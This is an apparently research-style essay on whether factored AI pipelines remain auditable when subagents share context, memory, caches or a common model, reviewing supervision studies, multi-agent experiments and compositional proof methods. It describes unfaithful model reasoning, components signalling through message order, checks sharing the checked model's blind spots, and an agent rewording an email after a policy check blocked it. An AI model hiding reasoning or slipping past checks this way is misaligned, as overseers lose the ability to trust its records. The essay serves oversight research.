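# Do Factored AI Pipelines Stay Auditable When Their Components Share Information?

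## Factored pipelines and what step-by-step checking assumes

A factored AI pipeline answers a question by splitting it into steps and giving each step to a separate model call or agent. A component is one unit of the pipeline, whether a single call, a program module or a subagent with its own task. A component's context is everything it can read while it does its step. People build systems this way partly for speed and cost, and partly for oversight, because someone who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge the small steps that produced it. A step check is a judgement of one component's output against its stated input and task.

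Step checks are easiest to interpret when each component works only from its stated input. In many current systems, the components also read the same files, write to the same memory and run on the same model. This sharing can change how much evidence a passed check provides, even when every check looks sound.

### From amplification to subagents

The term factored cognition comes from Ought, the research organisation that developed the literature-review assistant Elicit. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses it for any mechanism that breaks reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. That person can answer more than they could alone. Each copy could also call on 100 further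 copies, and so on. It is an open question which problems could still not be solved this way, given that no worker sees more than a small piece of the problem.

Ought built on a training proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called it iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. An expert receives a question, poses a subquestion, and gets an answer from a copy of the model in training. After a fixed number of these rounds, the expert writes the final answer, and the model learns to produce that answer directly. The improved model then answers later subquestions, so the expert and the copies together remain somewhat more capable than the model alone. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program as the expert. They prevented questions from interacting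 inside the network because questions "ought to be independent", but all the questions about one problem reused a single encoding of its context.

Iterated amplification discards the decomposition after training. The finished model answers directly, possibly by a quite different procedure, so an auditor has no steps to check. Ought began presenting its work on factored cognition in May 2018, and by 2022 it was publishing software for programs that keep the decomposition in place while they run.

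Today's agent systems have a similar structure. An orchestrator plans the work, assigns tasks to subagents and assembles their results. In Anthropic's Research feature, a planning agent creates agents that search in parallel, each in its own context window, according to a company description quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent in that programming agent as an isolated instance that returns only its result. Ought wanted small tasks so that people could inspect them, whereas Anthropic recommends subagents mainly to keep search results and logs out of the main conversation. The orchestrator therefore receives a summary without the work behind it. A single subagent's "step" can also be far longer than Ought had in mind.

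### Supervising the process or the outcome

Outcome supervision scores a system's final result and adjusts the whole system to raise that score. Process supervision judges the steps by which the system got there. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. The paper contrasts this with MuZero, a game-playing program made of three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the "world model" need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought warned that, similarly, if developers start from a meaningful decomposition and then train the whole pipeline on one overall score, its components soon stop making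 sense in isolation.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared a model that learned from final answers alone with one that learned to imitate human worked solutions. The two got almost the same share of grade-school problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the problems with correct answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and in 11.4% of the imitator's. The raters disagreed a lot, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must object to a solution and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The best system in the study had faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. On harder problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step*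 (2023) reported that process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of training data tried.

Training on outcomes alone can also teach a model to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues also trained scoring models purely on whether the final answer was right, and found that their scores matched human judgements of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on a similar effect. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the outcome is correct, but it is rewarded only for the prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step in a mathematical solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. So people no longer need to label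 steps by hand to train a decent step checker. How the checker was trained matters little for an audit, as long as it judges each step well.

### Did this study use a placebo?

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to groups, called arms, and compares the treatments the arms receive. A placebo imitates a treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants cannot tell which arm they are in. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built a pipeline at Ought that reads a paper and answers the question "Did this RCT use a placebo?" One route through that pipeline, somewhat simplified, has four steps:

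1. Find the sections of the paper that describe the trial arms.
2. Extract the arms from those sections.
3. Classify each arm as a placebo or not.
4. Write the answer.

Factored pipelines appeal to checkers because someone checking the classification needs only a short list of arms with their descriptions, and can skip the other ten pages of the paper.

The real pipeline also asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and it ran a separate route that put the placebo question to every paragraph and combined the answers. It classified 98% of 48 test cases correctly, against 71% for a simpler system that picked one paragraph and answered from that. The question is easy (a keyword search was right on 94%). Reppert and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement came from the paragraph route, and they could see from the traces why the route through the arms contributed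 almost nothing.

In one run, on a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the pipeline correctly extracted two arms, azithromycin and placebo, and noted that the placebo came in an identical bottle. When asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, the component returned "yes", which was clearly wrong given the identical bottles. The arms route therefore ended in "unclear", but the paragraph route returned "yes", and the combined answer was "yes", which was right. A check of the outcome would have missed the error, but a step check finds it in seconds. The same error occurred every time the arms route tentatively identified a placebo, as it went on to find that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in.

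Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer when debugging, but an auditor of a working pipeline usually does not and has to judge each step on its own logic.

### What an audit may claim

A pipeline is auditable if its record is complete and a check can use that record to find wrong steps and trace a failure to its source. An audit may claim that each step was right given its input, that the record is complete, or that a failure came from a particular step. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

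Checking a step shows only that its output was right given its input. Reppert and colleagues also built a pipeline to report how well trial participants kept to their treatment. Its first version got 64 answers wrong, and in 51 of those it reported that the paper did not mention adherence when it did. In all 51 cases, the selection component had given the answering component a paragraph that did not mention adherence, so the answering component was correct given its input and would have passed a step check.

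A log can also mislead by omission, even if every line is accurate. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a business agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and that the agent had reworded it and tried again. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on some field, such as whether a user approved an action, and the log omits that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Even a logged approval may not mean that anyone reviewed the action. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, when an agent in a Claude Code team, where several sessions work on one project, submits a plan to the team's lead for approval, the software approves it on arrival without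 the lead reviewing it.

Tracing a failure to a step requires knowing what each step relied on, but ordinary traces record only what each step did, as Nian and colleagues point out. Suppose the placebo pipeline gives a wrong answer and the log contains a wrong list of arms. Reppert and colleagues explain when we can safely blame the extraction. If the later component received the earlier output and had no other information from which it could solve the task, the earlier output must have been part of the cause. But if the classifier could also read the paper, it may have ignored the list.

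### Adding up the undetected errors

Passed step checks support a claim about the final answer through some simple arithmetic. Suppose that at each of the four steps, in 2% of runs, the component makes an error and the step check misses it. In 1,000 runs that spoils 20 runs at each step, so at most 80 runs in all. Write $A_i$ for the event that step $i$ is wrong given its input and passes its check anyway. A wrong final answer can get through all the checks only if at least one of these events occurs, so

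$$P(\text{wrong answer passes every check}) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + P(A_3) + P(A_4) = 4 \times 0.02 = 0.08.$$

This does not require the errors to be independent, because dependence between the steps' errors can change the total but never raise it above the sum of their error rates. If the errors are independent, the total is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 7.8%. If all four components fail on the same badly written papers, the total can be as low as 2%. It reaches 8% only when no two errors occur in the same run.

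The bound has limits even when its assumptions hold. The 8% is a share of all runs, so if the checks reject half of them, as many as 16% of the remaining answers could be wrong. The bound also weakens as steps are added, and at 50 steps the sum reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Reppert and colleagues designed their trace viewer for runs of hundreds to thousands of model calls, and a pipeline of 400 calls would need an undetected error rate of 0.02% per call to keep the total at 8%. Overlapping routes can prevent an error from spoiling the final answer, as in the azithromycin case, but how much they help depends on how independent they are.

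The 2% is also fairly hard to achieve, since a component that errs in 4% of runs needs a check that catches half of its errors. On AgentProcessBench, which tests how well models label the steps in tool-using agents' runs, the best of the small models that Fan and colleagues trained reached 49.1% accuracy at locating the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reported that first-error accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs across the models tested, with generally smaller drops for frontier models. Pipelines of short, narrow steps should be easier to check than these long agent runs, which is much of the case for factoring.

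Besides the numbers, the argument requires the step tasks to be jointly sufficient, meaning that if every component does its stated task correctly, the final answer is correct. It also requires each error rate to hold for the inputs the step actually receives.

Joint sufficiency can fail even when the components share nothing. Some papers in Ought's test set reported several trials, some blinded and some not, and no step in the four-step version identifies which trial the question is about. Every step could therefore pass while the answer described the wrong trial. Fan and colleagues quantify this gap as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known. They expect it to be small in mathematics, where valid steps nearly determine the answer, and larger where step labels determine success only indirectly. Their training method helped much less on agent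 tasks than on mathematics, which is consistent with that expectation, although weaker models or harder labels could also explain the difference. Insufficiency is a defect of the plan, so a reviewer can look for it before the pipeline runs.

Of these premises, sharing threatens the one about inputs. An error rate is an average over some set of inputs. Suppose a developer tests the classification step on clean lists of arms and measures an undetected error rate of 2%. In the running pipeline, one list in twenty arrives with a stray comment from the extractor ("probably open-label", meaning that participants knew their treatment), and for those lists the rate is 50%. The true rate is $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 50\%$, or 4.4%, more than double the 2% used in the calculation. If the comment arrived by some route other than the stated input, the person checking the step would have no reason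 to suspect it.

### Four ways components share information

Components share information most visibly through a common context or a shared store, such as a memory, a set of files or a codebase that several of them can read and write. In Claude Code, most subagents load the same project instruction files at startup, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A fixed file does little harm to step checks, since a checker can treat it as part of every stated input. A store that components rewrite during the run is harder to handle. Claude Code also has agent teams, whose members work from a shared task list and can message one another directly. Teams are experimental and off by default, but once a user turns them on, Claude Code can form one without being asked. In the placebo pipeline, a shared notes file could carry the extractor's guess to the classifier while the checker looked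 only at the list of arms.

Components can also leave traces in the environment that nobody intended as communication, such as temporary files, half-finished edits, and state on a server. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a case involving the cache where a server keeps its intermediate computations on text a model has already processed. In tests across seven families of open-weight models, an agent abandoned a line of work and the software removed the abandoned text from the next request, but the cache stayed. The leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Anyone who checked those decisions against the logged request would have been using the wrong input. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep their cache after an aborted turn, so 25 in 63 is not a general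 rate for deployed systems.

Components can pass extra information inside messages that the design permits. The extractor sends a list of arms, and the design probably leaves the order open. If the extractor always puts the arm it takes for the placebo first, and the classifier has learned this pattern, the order also conveys the extractor's judgment about which arm is the placebo. A checker who compares the list with the paper finds every entry correct. Deliberately hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one is called steganography, but this kind of pattern could arise without anyone intending it.

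Common training differs from the other ways components share information because nothing needs to pass between them during the run. Subagents in Claude Code use the main conversation's model by default, so a phrase that misleads one component may well mislead the next. The sum of the steps' undetected error rates is still a valid upper bound in that case, as long as each rate is correct. But a step's rate can be too low if it was calculated without accounting for a blind spot shared by the step and its check. If a component errs in 10% of runs and a check misses 20% of errors in general, the undetected rate is 2%, and the bound for four such steps is 8%. If the same model does the checking and misses exactly the errors it tends to make, the rate can rise to 10% and the bound to 40%.

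## Isolated steps and shared context compared

Isolation is the obvious way to limit what components share. Each component gets a fresh context containing only its own task, so it can learn from the others during a run only through its stated input. That should give a checker the right input to check against, though isolation can't remove what the components share from common training.

The evidence that isolation helps with auditing comes mostly from one 2023 experiment. The evidence on whether components solve more tasks when they share information is newer and more extensive, but those studies did not test whether anyone could still check the steps.

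### One context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason before answering a multiple-choice question. One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

- **Chain of thought:** the model writes out its reasoning in one go, then answers.
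- **Decomposition in one context:** the model writes a subquestion, answers it, and moves on to the next (The Shins formed in 1996, Paramore in 2004). All of this happens in one context, which also contains the original question.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes the subquestions, and separate calls answer them, each seeing only its own subquestion and some general instructions and examples. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into it. A final call gets the original question with the list of subquestions and answers, and picks an option.

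The second method, decomposition in one context, is useful because it changes only the format of the reasoning. Factoring normally also changes what each component can see.

The model was a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. It answered 300 questions from each of four test sets: HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts), StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

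Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how faithful the written reasoning was, meaning how well it reflected the way the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so their tests were indirect. They cut the reasoning off at each step and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step or two, it probably isn't using the rest. They also had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerate the later steps and answer again. In a third test, they biased the prompt by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the right answer in every worked example. The reasoning never mentioned these biases, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence missing from the record.

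| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (truncation score, higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every example had answer "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

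Most of the improvement on the corruption test came from the subquestion format, with isolation adding about five points. On the truncation test, nearly all of the improvement came from isolation. The suggested-answer test separates the effects of format and isolation most clearly. The format alone made the model more suggestible than plain chain of thought did, while isolation cut the loss to less than a third of its size in a shared context. This is plausible because a component that sees only "When was Paramore formed?" gets no hint of which answer the user favours. The last row shows no real difference between the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

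Isolation didn't remove the whole problem. The call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer both still use the original question, which probably explains much of the remaining 9.2-point loss. About two-thirds of the answers stayed the same after a step was corrupted. Some of those steps may not have mattered, but the model could also answer 72.8% of the questions correctly with no reasoning, so the final call could often be right without using the steps. An auditor who finds a wrong step therefore can't assume that it affected the answer.

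These tests measure whether the answer depends on the recorded steps. There is little point in checking the steps unless it does. Even then, someone has to notice the error, and nobody in this experiment tried to.

Factored decomposition was also 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense out of context, got no useful answer, and then repeated them. Occasionally the subanswers supported several options and the model picked the right one without explaining why. In such a case, every recorded step could pass a check even though the record would lack the reasoning that determined the answer.

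Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and left open whether training could remove the trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. Later work extends the concern about unfaithful reasoning to agents. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool can be after-the-fact justifications. It argues that current agent frameworks don't verify what an agent believes before it acts, so unsupported reasoning can end up in memory. A later component may then receive that reasoning as ordinary input, and giving the component a fresh context doesn't prevent this.

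### How much should one component see?

Isolation controls where a component's information comes from but doesn't limit the amount, so an isolated component could still read a whole book. Paul Christiano and the AI safety researcher William Saunders discussed a stricter approach, low-bandwidth oversight, in which whoever does a step sees only a very small piece of information at a time and has to ask subquestions to learn more. Under high-bandwidth oversight, they can look at a large input at once.

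The argument for low bandwidth is mainly about security. Some inputs will mislead a person or a model, and the fewer possible inputs there are, the easier it is to find the bad ones in advance. A step that receives 20 yes-or-no facts has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, or about a million, so a developer could test all of them. There are far too many possible pages of text to test them all.

The drawback is that many skills depend on seeing many things together. A translator may choose a word because of the tone of the whole passage, without being able to say why. Under low-bandwidth oversight, someone would have to break that judgement into small, explicit steps, which may be very hard or impossible.

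Isolation makes it more likely that the stated input is the complete input, and low bandwidth keeps that input short enough for an auditor to examine properly. The 2023 experiment had isolation and fairly short subquestions, but nothing close to a million-input limit. Most current subagents are high-bandwidth, since a coding subagent may read dozens of files before it reports back.

### People working in short turns

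Before language models could do this kind of work, people stood in for the components. In Ought's Relay Programming experiment, participants worked together on puzzles like those in Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. In a relay, each person works for a short time and leaves notes, and the next person has to continue from them.

*solving math problems by relay* describes a step that suited this format. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. But the groups found the problems difficult overall, and the organisers learned little about factored cognition from the result because it was unclear what had caused the difficulty.

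The relays tested whether people could solve problems this way, while another Ought experiment, from January 2020, was closer to an audit. Ought wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. The experiment directly tested whether people can check steps in isolation, and the result is fairly discouraging given how short the arguments were.

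John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was much more pessimistic about the whole approach in his essay *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). He argued that people are generally bad at splitting hard problems into parts that others can solve separately, and that systems built from imitations of people would inherit this weakness. He accepted that markets and production lines split some problems very well, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But if factoring is the main strategy for alignment, it has to work on nearly every subproblem, and one that nobody can split may be enough to make the strategy fail.

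Some replies pointed out that groups do things no individual could, often because different people work on different parts. Adding people to a company may have diminishing returns, but it is hard to believe that the returns are zero. Others defended Ought, arguing that a few people with limited time were unlikely to solve hard textbook exercises without having read the book, and that Ought had much larger trees of workers in mind, perhaps with software producing some of the decompositions. Ought had also chosen experiments whose success would support a case for safety, so their failure is weaker evidence about whether factoring can work. Wentworth thought that everyday examples of people failing to split problems provided far more evidence than any experiment.

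Wentworth's argument is strongest against factoring as a universal method, but an auditor doesn't need every task to be split. Many useful tasks split well, such as determining whether a trial used a placebo. When part of a task can't be split, the developer can give it to one component with all the context it needs. That step will be about as hard to check as the same work in an unfactored system, but the other steps stay small.

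### Does sharing help agents solve more tasks?

People who build agent systems mostly choose a layout for accuracy, speed and cost. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of layouts on such measures, found mixed results on whether agents should communicate. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and layout, covering finance, web browsing, office work, software, terminal tasks and planning in Minecraft. Every layout had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

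| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator with each agent | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each agent, plus some messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

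The error amplification figure of 17.2 in the last column is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures, error amplification did not significantly predict success on its own.

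The independent agents probably did poorly more because their work went unchecked than because they were isolated. Their aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The working agents in the centralised layout can't talk to each other either, but an orchestrator cross-checks their work before combining it. This layout had the lowest error amplification of the four multi-agent layouts, and it is the closest of them to a factored pipeline with step checks. However, the experiment had no layout that would cleanly separate the effect of missing checks from that of missing communication.

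Agents that communicated also had a lower rate of context omission, which means failing to use something already established that the current step needed. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% with decentralised communication and 8.3% with an orchestrator. But more communication also created other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting task assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in the centralised layout and 12.4% in the hybrid one.

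Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings. On Minecraft planning, the teams solved only 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralised team used one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, when only the third was needed. Averaged over all tasks and layouts, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%. The best models in the study were GPT-5 and its contemporaries, working with an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per trial, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents on long tasks.

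*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that an orchestrator keeps errors from spreading. It found that an error quickly reached nearly every agent in layouts that were densely connected or had a central hub, and spread more slowly in decentralised ones. The two results may differ because a hub can stop an error if it checks what it receives, but can pass the error to every agent if it only forwards messages. Neither study tested this explanation.

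Splitting up the context can also improve performance by itself. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe a system for operating Android phones that divides planning, tracking progress, reading the screen, deciding and acting among five agents. When they gave all those jobs to one agent and kept nearly everything else, the success rate on 90 tasks fell from 79.4% to 53.3%. Removing any other single component made no clear difference.

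The reason the split helped so much isn't obvious. Favreau and colleagues designed it partly to keep planning notes and action logs from cluttering one context. But when they classified 105 failures of a simpler single-agent version, none came from such clutter, and only 12 came from any problem with managing context. These figures are for completed phone tasks, and the study doesn't show whether five agents' records are easier to check than one's.

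### A log that nobody can edit

On long tasks, isolated agents waste time repeating each other's work, and the main agent that coordinates them wastes time waiting. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a task that involved building the processor, graphics and audio of a retro games console. With ordinary subagents, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for them. The paper's alternative, Decentralized Language Models (DeLM), removes the main agent. Several agents take items from a shared task queue, publish short findings to a shared log, and each produce a complete solution.

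The log is append-only, so agents can add entries but not change or delete them. An entry can record a finding, a failed approach or a finished subtask, and it can include files. An agent that discovers a mistake adds a new entry about it. Agents read the log when they start, before taking on a new subproblem and before submitting.

With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents solved 85.0% of ten long terminal tasks, compared with 71.7% for the best alternative. With Claude Opus 5.5, they solved 93.3%, compared with 81.7%, and took about half as long as Claude Code. The speed seems to come from sharing. When Mao and colleagues replaced the log with direct messages, two agents were hardly faster than one, and accuracy with GPT-6 Astra fell by three points. They explain that direct messages don't build up into a record agents can go back to.

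That record is useful to an auditor too. In DeLM a mistaken claim stays on record, whereas in a shared notes file that agents could edit, it might disappear after another agent had relied on it. DeLM also keeps a copy of any attached file as it was when the agent published it. An agent's own copy of a file changes only when the agent deliberately imports a shared one. This prevents one form of interference, where one component changes a file while another is relying on it.

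Other parts of the design make step checks harder. The instructions allow agents to publish a result without running new checks first, and tell them to reuse relevant evidence from others without repeating it. Agents also revise what they have shared. In 720 agent runs, they imported shared files 5,237 times, and in 80.3% of the runs an agent later imported a newer version of a file it already had. In one task, the first agent shared a program for matching records before tuning its settings, and the second agent developed the next stage on the early results. To check the second agent's work at that point, an auditor needs the early version rather than the final one.

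A mistake in a shared result can also affect several solutions. Mao and colleagues give this as one reason accuracy on the terminal tasks fell by three to four points when they increased the number of agents from two to four. The drop could easily be noise, because there were only ten tasks with three runs of each, and four agents did better than two on another benchmark. Their explanation is still plausible, because each agent builds less of its own solution when there are more agents.

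Avoiding duplicate work also removes a possible check on the results. While designing an optical device, two agents started adjusting the same five settings. One noticed the overlap in the log and stopped its search. This saved time, but two separate searches that arrived at similar settings would have been some evidence that the settings were good.

One way to protect a shared context is to check entries before other agents see them. *Proxifield* (2026) uses a model to compare an agent's short summary with the notes it came from, and to compare any plans or conclusions in those notes with the agent's original report. The checker rejects a summary that invents something, sounds too confident or leaves out an important qualification. It is instructed to "judge representation only", so a false conclusion passes if the agent actually reached it. The check is valid for the summarising step, but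 passing it doesn't show that an entry is true.

DeLM's results cover accuracy, time and cost. An interesting experiment would compare how long a person takes to find an error planted in a DeLM log with how long they take to find one in the record of an orchestrator and its subagents.

### Subagents that never see the original problem

In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) kept the subagents much more isolated. In the standard version of Hermes, a main agent works on a problem in a context of 8,000 tokens and can start up to three subagents at each of two steps. Each subagent sees only the task that the main agent writes for it, not the original problem, the main agent's conversation or the other subagents. It returns a short report, and the main agent combines the reports into an answer.

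Some problems suit isolated steps very well. Li and colleagues made practice problems by joining pairs of unrelated ones. In one example, the first part starts with 1990 and, 100 times over, squares the number, adds one and sums the digits of the result, which gives 11. The second part counts the four-digit numbers whose digits sum to 12, which gives 342. The final answer is the sum, 353. A checker can verify each part without knowing about the other, then check the addition.

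But the main agent is allowed to put the complete problem into a subagent's task. Hermes has three solution strategies, and in two of them several subagents try to solve the full problem, either with different methods or with no particular method. A subagent can therefore be isolated from the original conversation and still receive the whole problem. Its "step" is then a whole solution, and its report leaves out the full derivation.

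Training on final answers seems to discourage models from splitting problems into small steps. Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B first on successful examples from stronger models and then with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on competition problems with Hermes rose from 16.2% to 47.3%, above the 37.1% it scored in a single context before training. It also split those problems into parts much less often, although it still split problems that were designed to be split. Ought had warned that training on an overall score can make the components hard to interpret. In this case the messages remain readable, but training gives the model less incentive to produce small steps.

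Hermes can also have subagents verify an answer, in which case the main agent includes its candidate answer in the task. This is worryingly similar to the suggested-answer test from 2023, in which even factored decomposition lost 9.2 points. Current models may be much less suggestible, particularly in mathematics, but Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't settle whether they are. Hermes also allows the more cautious option of having a new subagent solve the problem without seeing the candidate, then comparing the two answers.

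### A swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and independent agents found 21

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which sharing appeared to help greatly. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was valid and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 in a run where independent agents searched assigned sections of the code.

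Differences in token use and search area explain most of that gap. The swarm used 27 million tokens and found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found about 3.2 per million. The independent agents also had to stay within each project's core directories, where the swarm found only about half of its vulnerabilities. Counting only those, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' rate.

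This adjustment may be too harsh, as it counts all of the swarm's tokens but only half of its finds. But Anthropic could also have let the independent agents search wherever they liked. The experiment changed the search area and the communication at the same time, so it can't show how much the forum contributed. The agents in the swarm built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, which may have helped. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, and the independent agents found nine that the swarm missed, even though the swarm used about four times as many tokens.

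The result measures success at finding vulnerabilities, a task where sharing does relatively little harm to checking. A checker can test a reported vulnerability without knowing how the agent found it or what it read on the forum. A bad idea on the forum may waste a lot of tokens, but it shouldn't reach the final list unless the arbiter makes a mistake (Anthropic gives no error rate for the arbiter). Anthropic also notes that the agents don't build directly on each other's work, so one agent missing a bug doesn't undermine another's findings. In a pipeline where each step uses the previous answer, a checker can't test the final answer without knowing how it was produced.

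### When groups fail to pool what they know

Agents that can share information may not share what matters. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists have long used with people. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the first candidate, but each agent also knows something that the others don't, and together these private facts show that the second candidate is better. The agents discuss the decision and then vote.

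Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favor the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. So the models could weigh the evidence when they had it, and the discussion failed because either an agent didn't mention its private fact or the group didn't give that fact enough weight. A unanimous vote would also be weak evidence that the group was right, since Anthropic saw in other experiments that agents on the same model often make the same choices.

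The accuracy figures measure task success, but the failure also matters for audits. Each agent's vote can be reasonable given what it knew and what the others told it, so all four votes could pass a step check even though the group's decision is wrong. If an agent never mentioned its private fact, the transcript won't contain it, and an auditor would need to see what each agent knew at the start. Isolated components can also miss a decisive fact if the plan doesn't send it to the component that needs it.

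## Why proofs of separate parts fail when the parts share state

Every step in a pipeline can pass its check while the answer is still wrong, because one component affected another. Programmers first met this problem in programs whose parts run at the same time and use the same memory. By the mid-1970s they could state exactly when separate proofs of the parts together prove a property of the whole program. Such proofs are called compositional. AI components lack much of what these proof methods need, but the methods still give the clearest account of how sharing undermines a check.

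### What a proof of one part establishes

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims about programs, the Hoare triple:

$$\{P\}\; S\; \{Q\}$$

The triple $\{P\}\; S\; \{Q\}$ means that if the precondition $P$ holds when program $S$ starts, and $S$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards. For example, $\{x=0\}\; x := x+1\; \{x=1\}$ is true because adding 1 to 0 gives 1. A step check also judges an output against a stated input, but it covers a single run, whereas a triple covers every run that starts with $P$ true.

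Triples are useful because they combine. Jones (2023), in *Three Early Formal Approaches to the Verification of Concurrent Programs*, gives Hoare's rule for two programs that run one after the other:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; S_1\; \{Q\} \qquad \{Q\}\; S_2\; \{R\}}{\{P\}\; S_1; S_2\; \{R\}}$$

If the triples above the line are true, so is the one below it. Someone proving $S_2$ correct needs to know $Q$ but not how $S_1$ works. Step checks in a factored pipeline depend on the same idea, and in the placebo example a correct list of trial arms plays the role of $Q$.

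Hoare also proposed a rule for two programs that run at the same time and have no variables in common:

$$\frac{\{P_1\}\; S_1\; \{Q_1\} \qquad \{P_2\}\; S_2\; \{Q_2\}}{\{P_1 \wedge P_2\}\; S_1 \parallel S_2\; \{Q_1 \wedge Q_2\}}$$

If one program uses only $x$ and the other only $y$, both postconditions hold at the end, whatever order their actions happen in.

### Two correct parts and one wrong total

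Now suppose that two parts both run $x := x+1$ on the same $x$, which starts at 0. Each part on its own takes $x$ from 0 to 1. If one part finishes before the other starts, $x$ ends at 2. Applying the rule for separate variables would wrongly give 1, because the second part's proof assumes that $x$ is 0 when that part starts, and the first part has already changed it.

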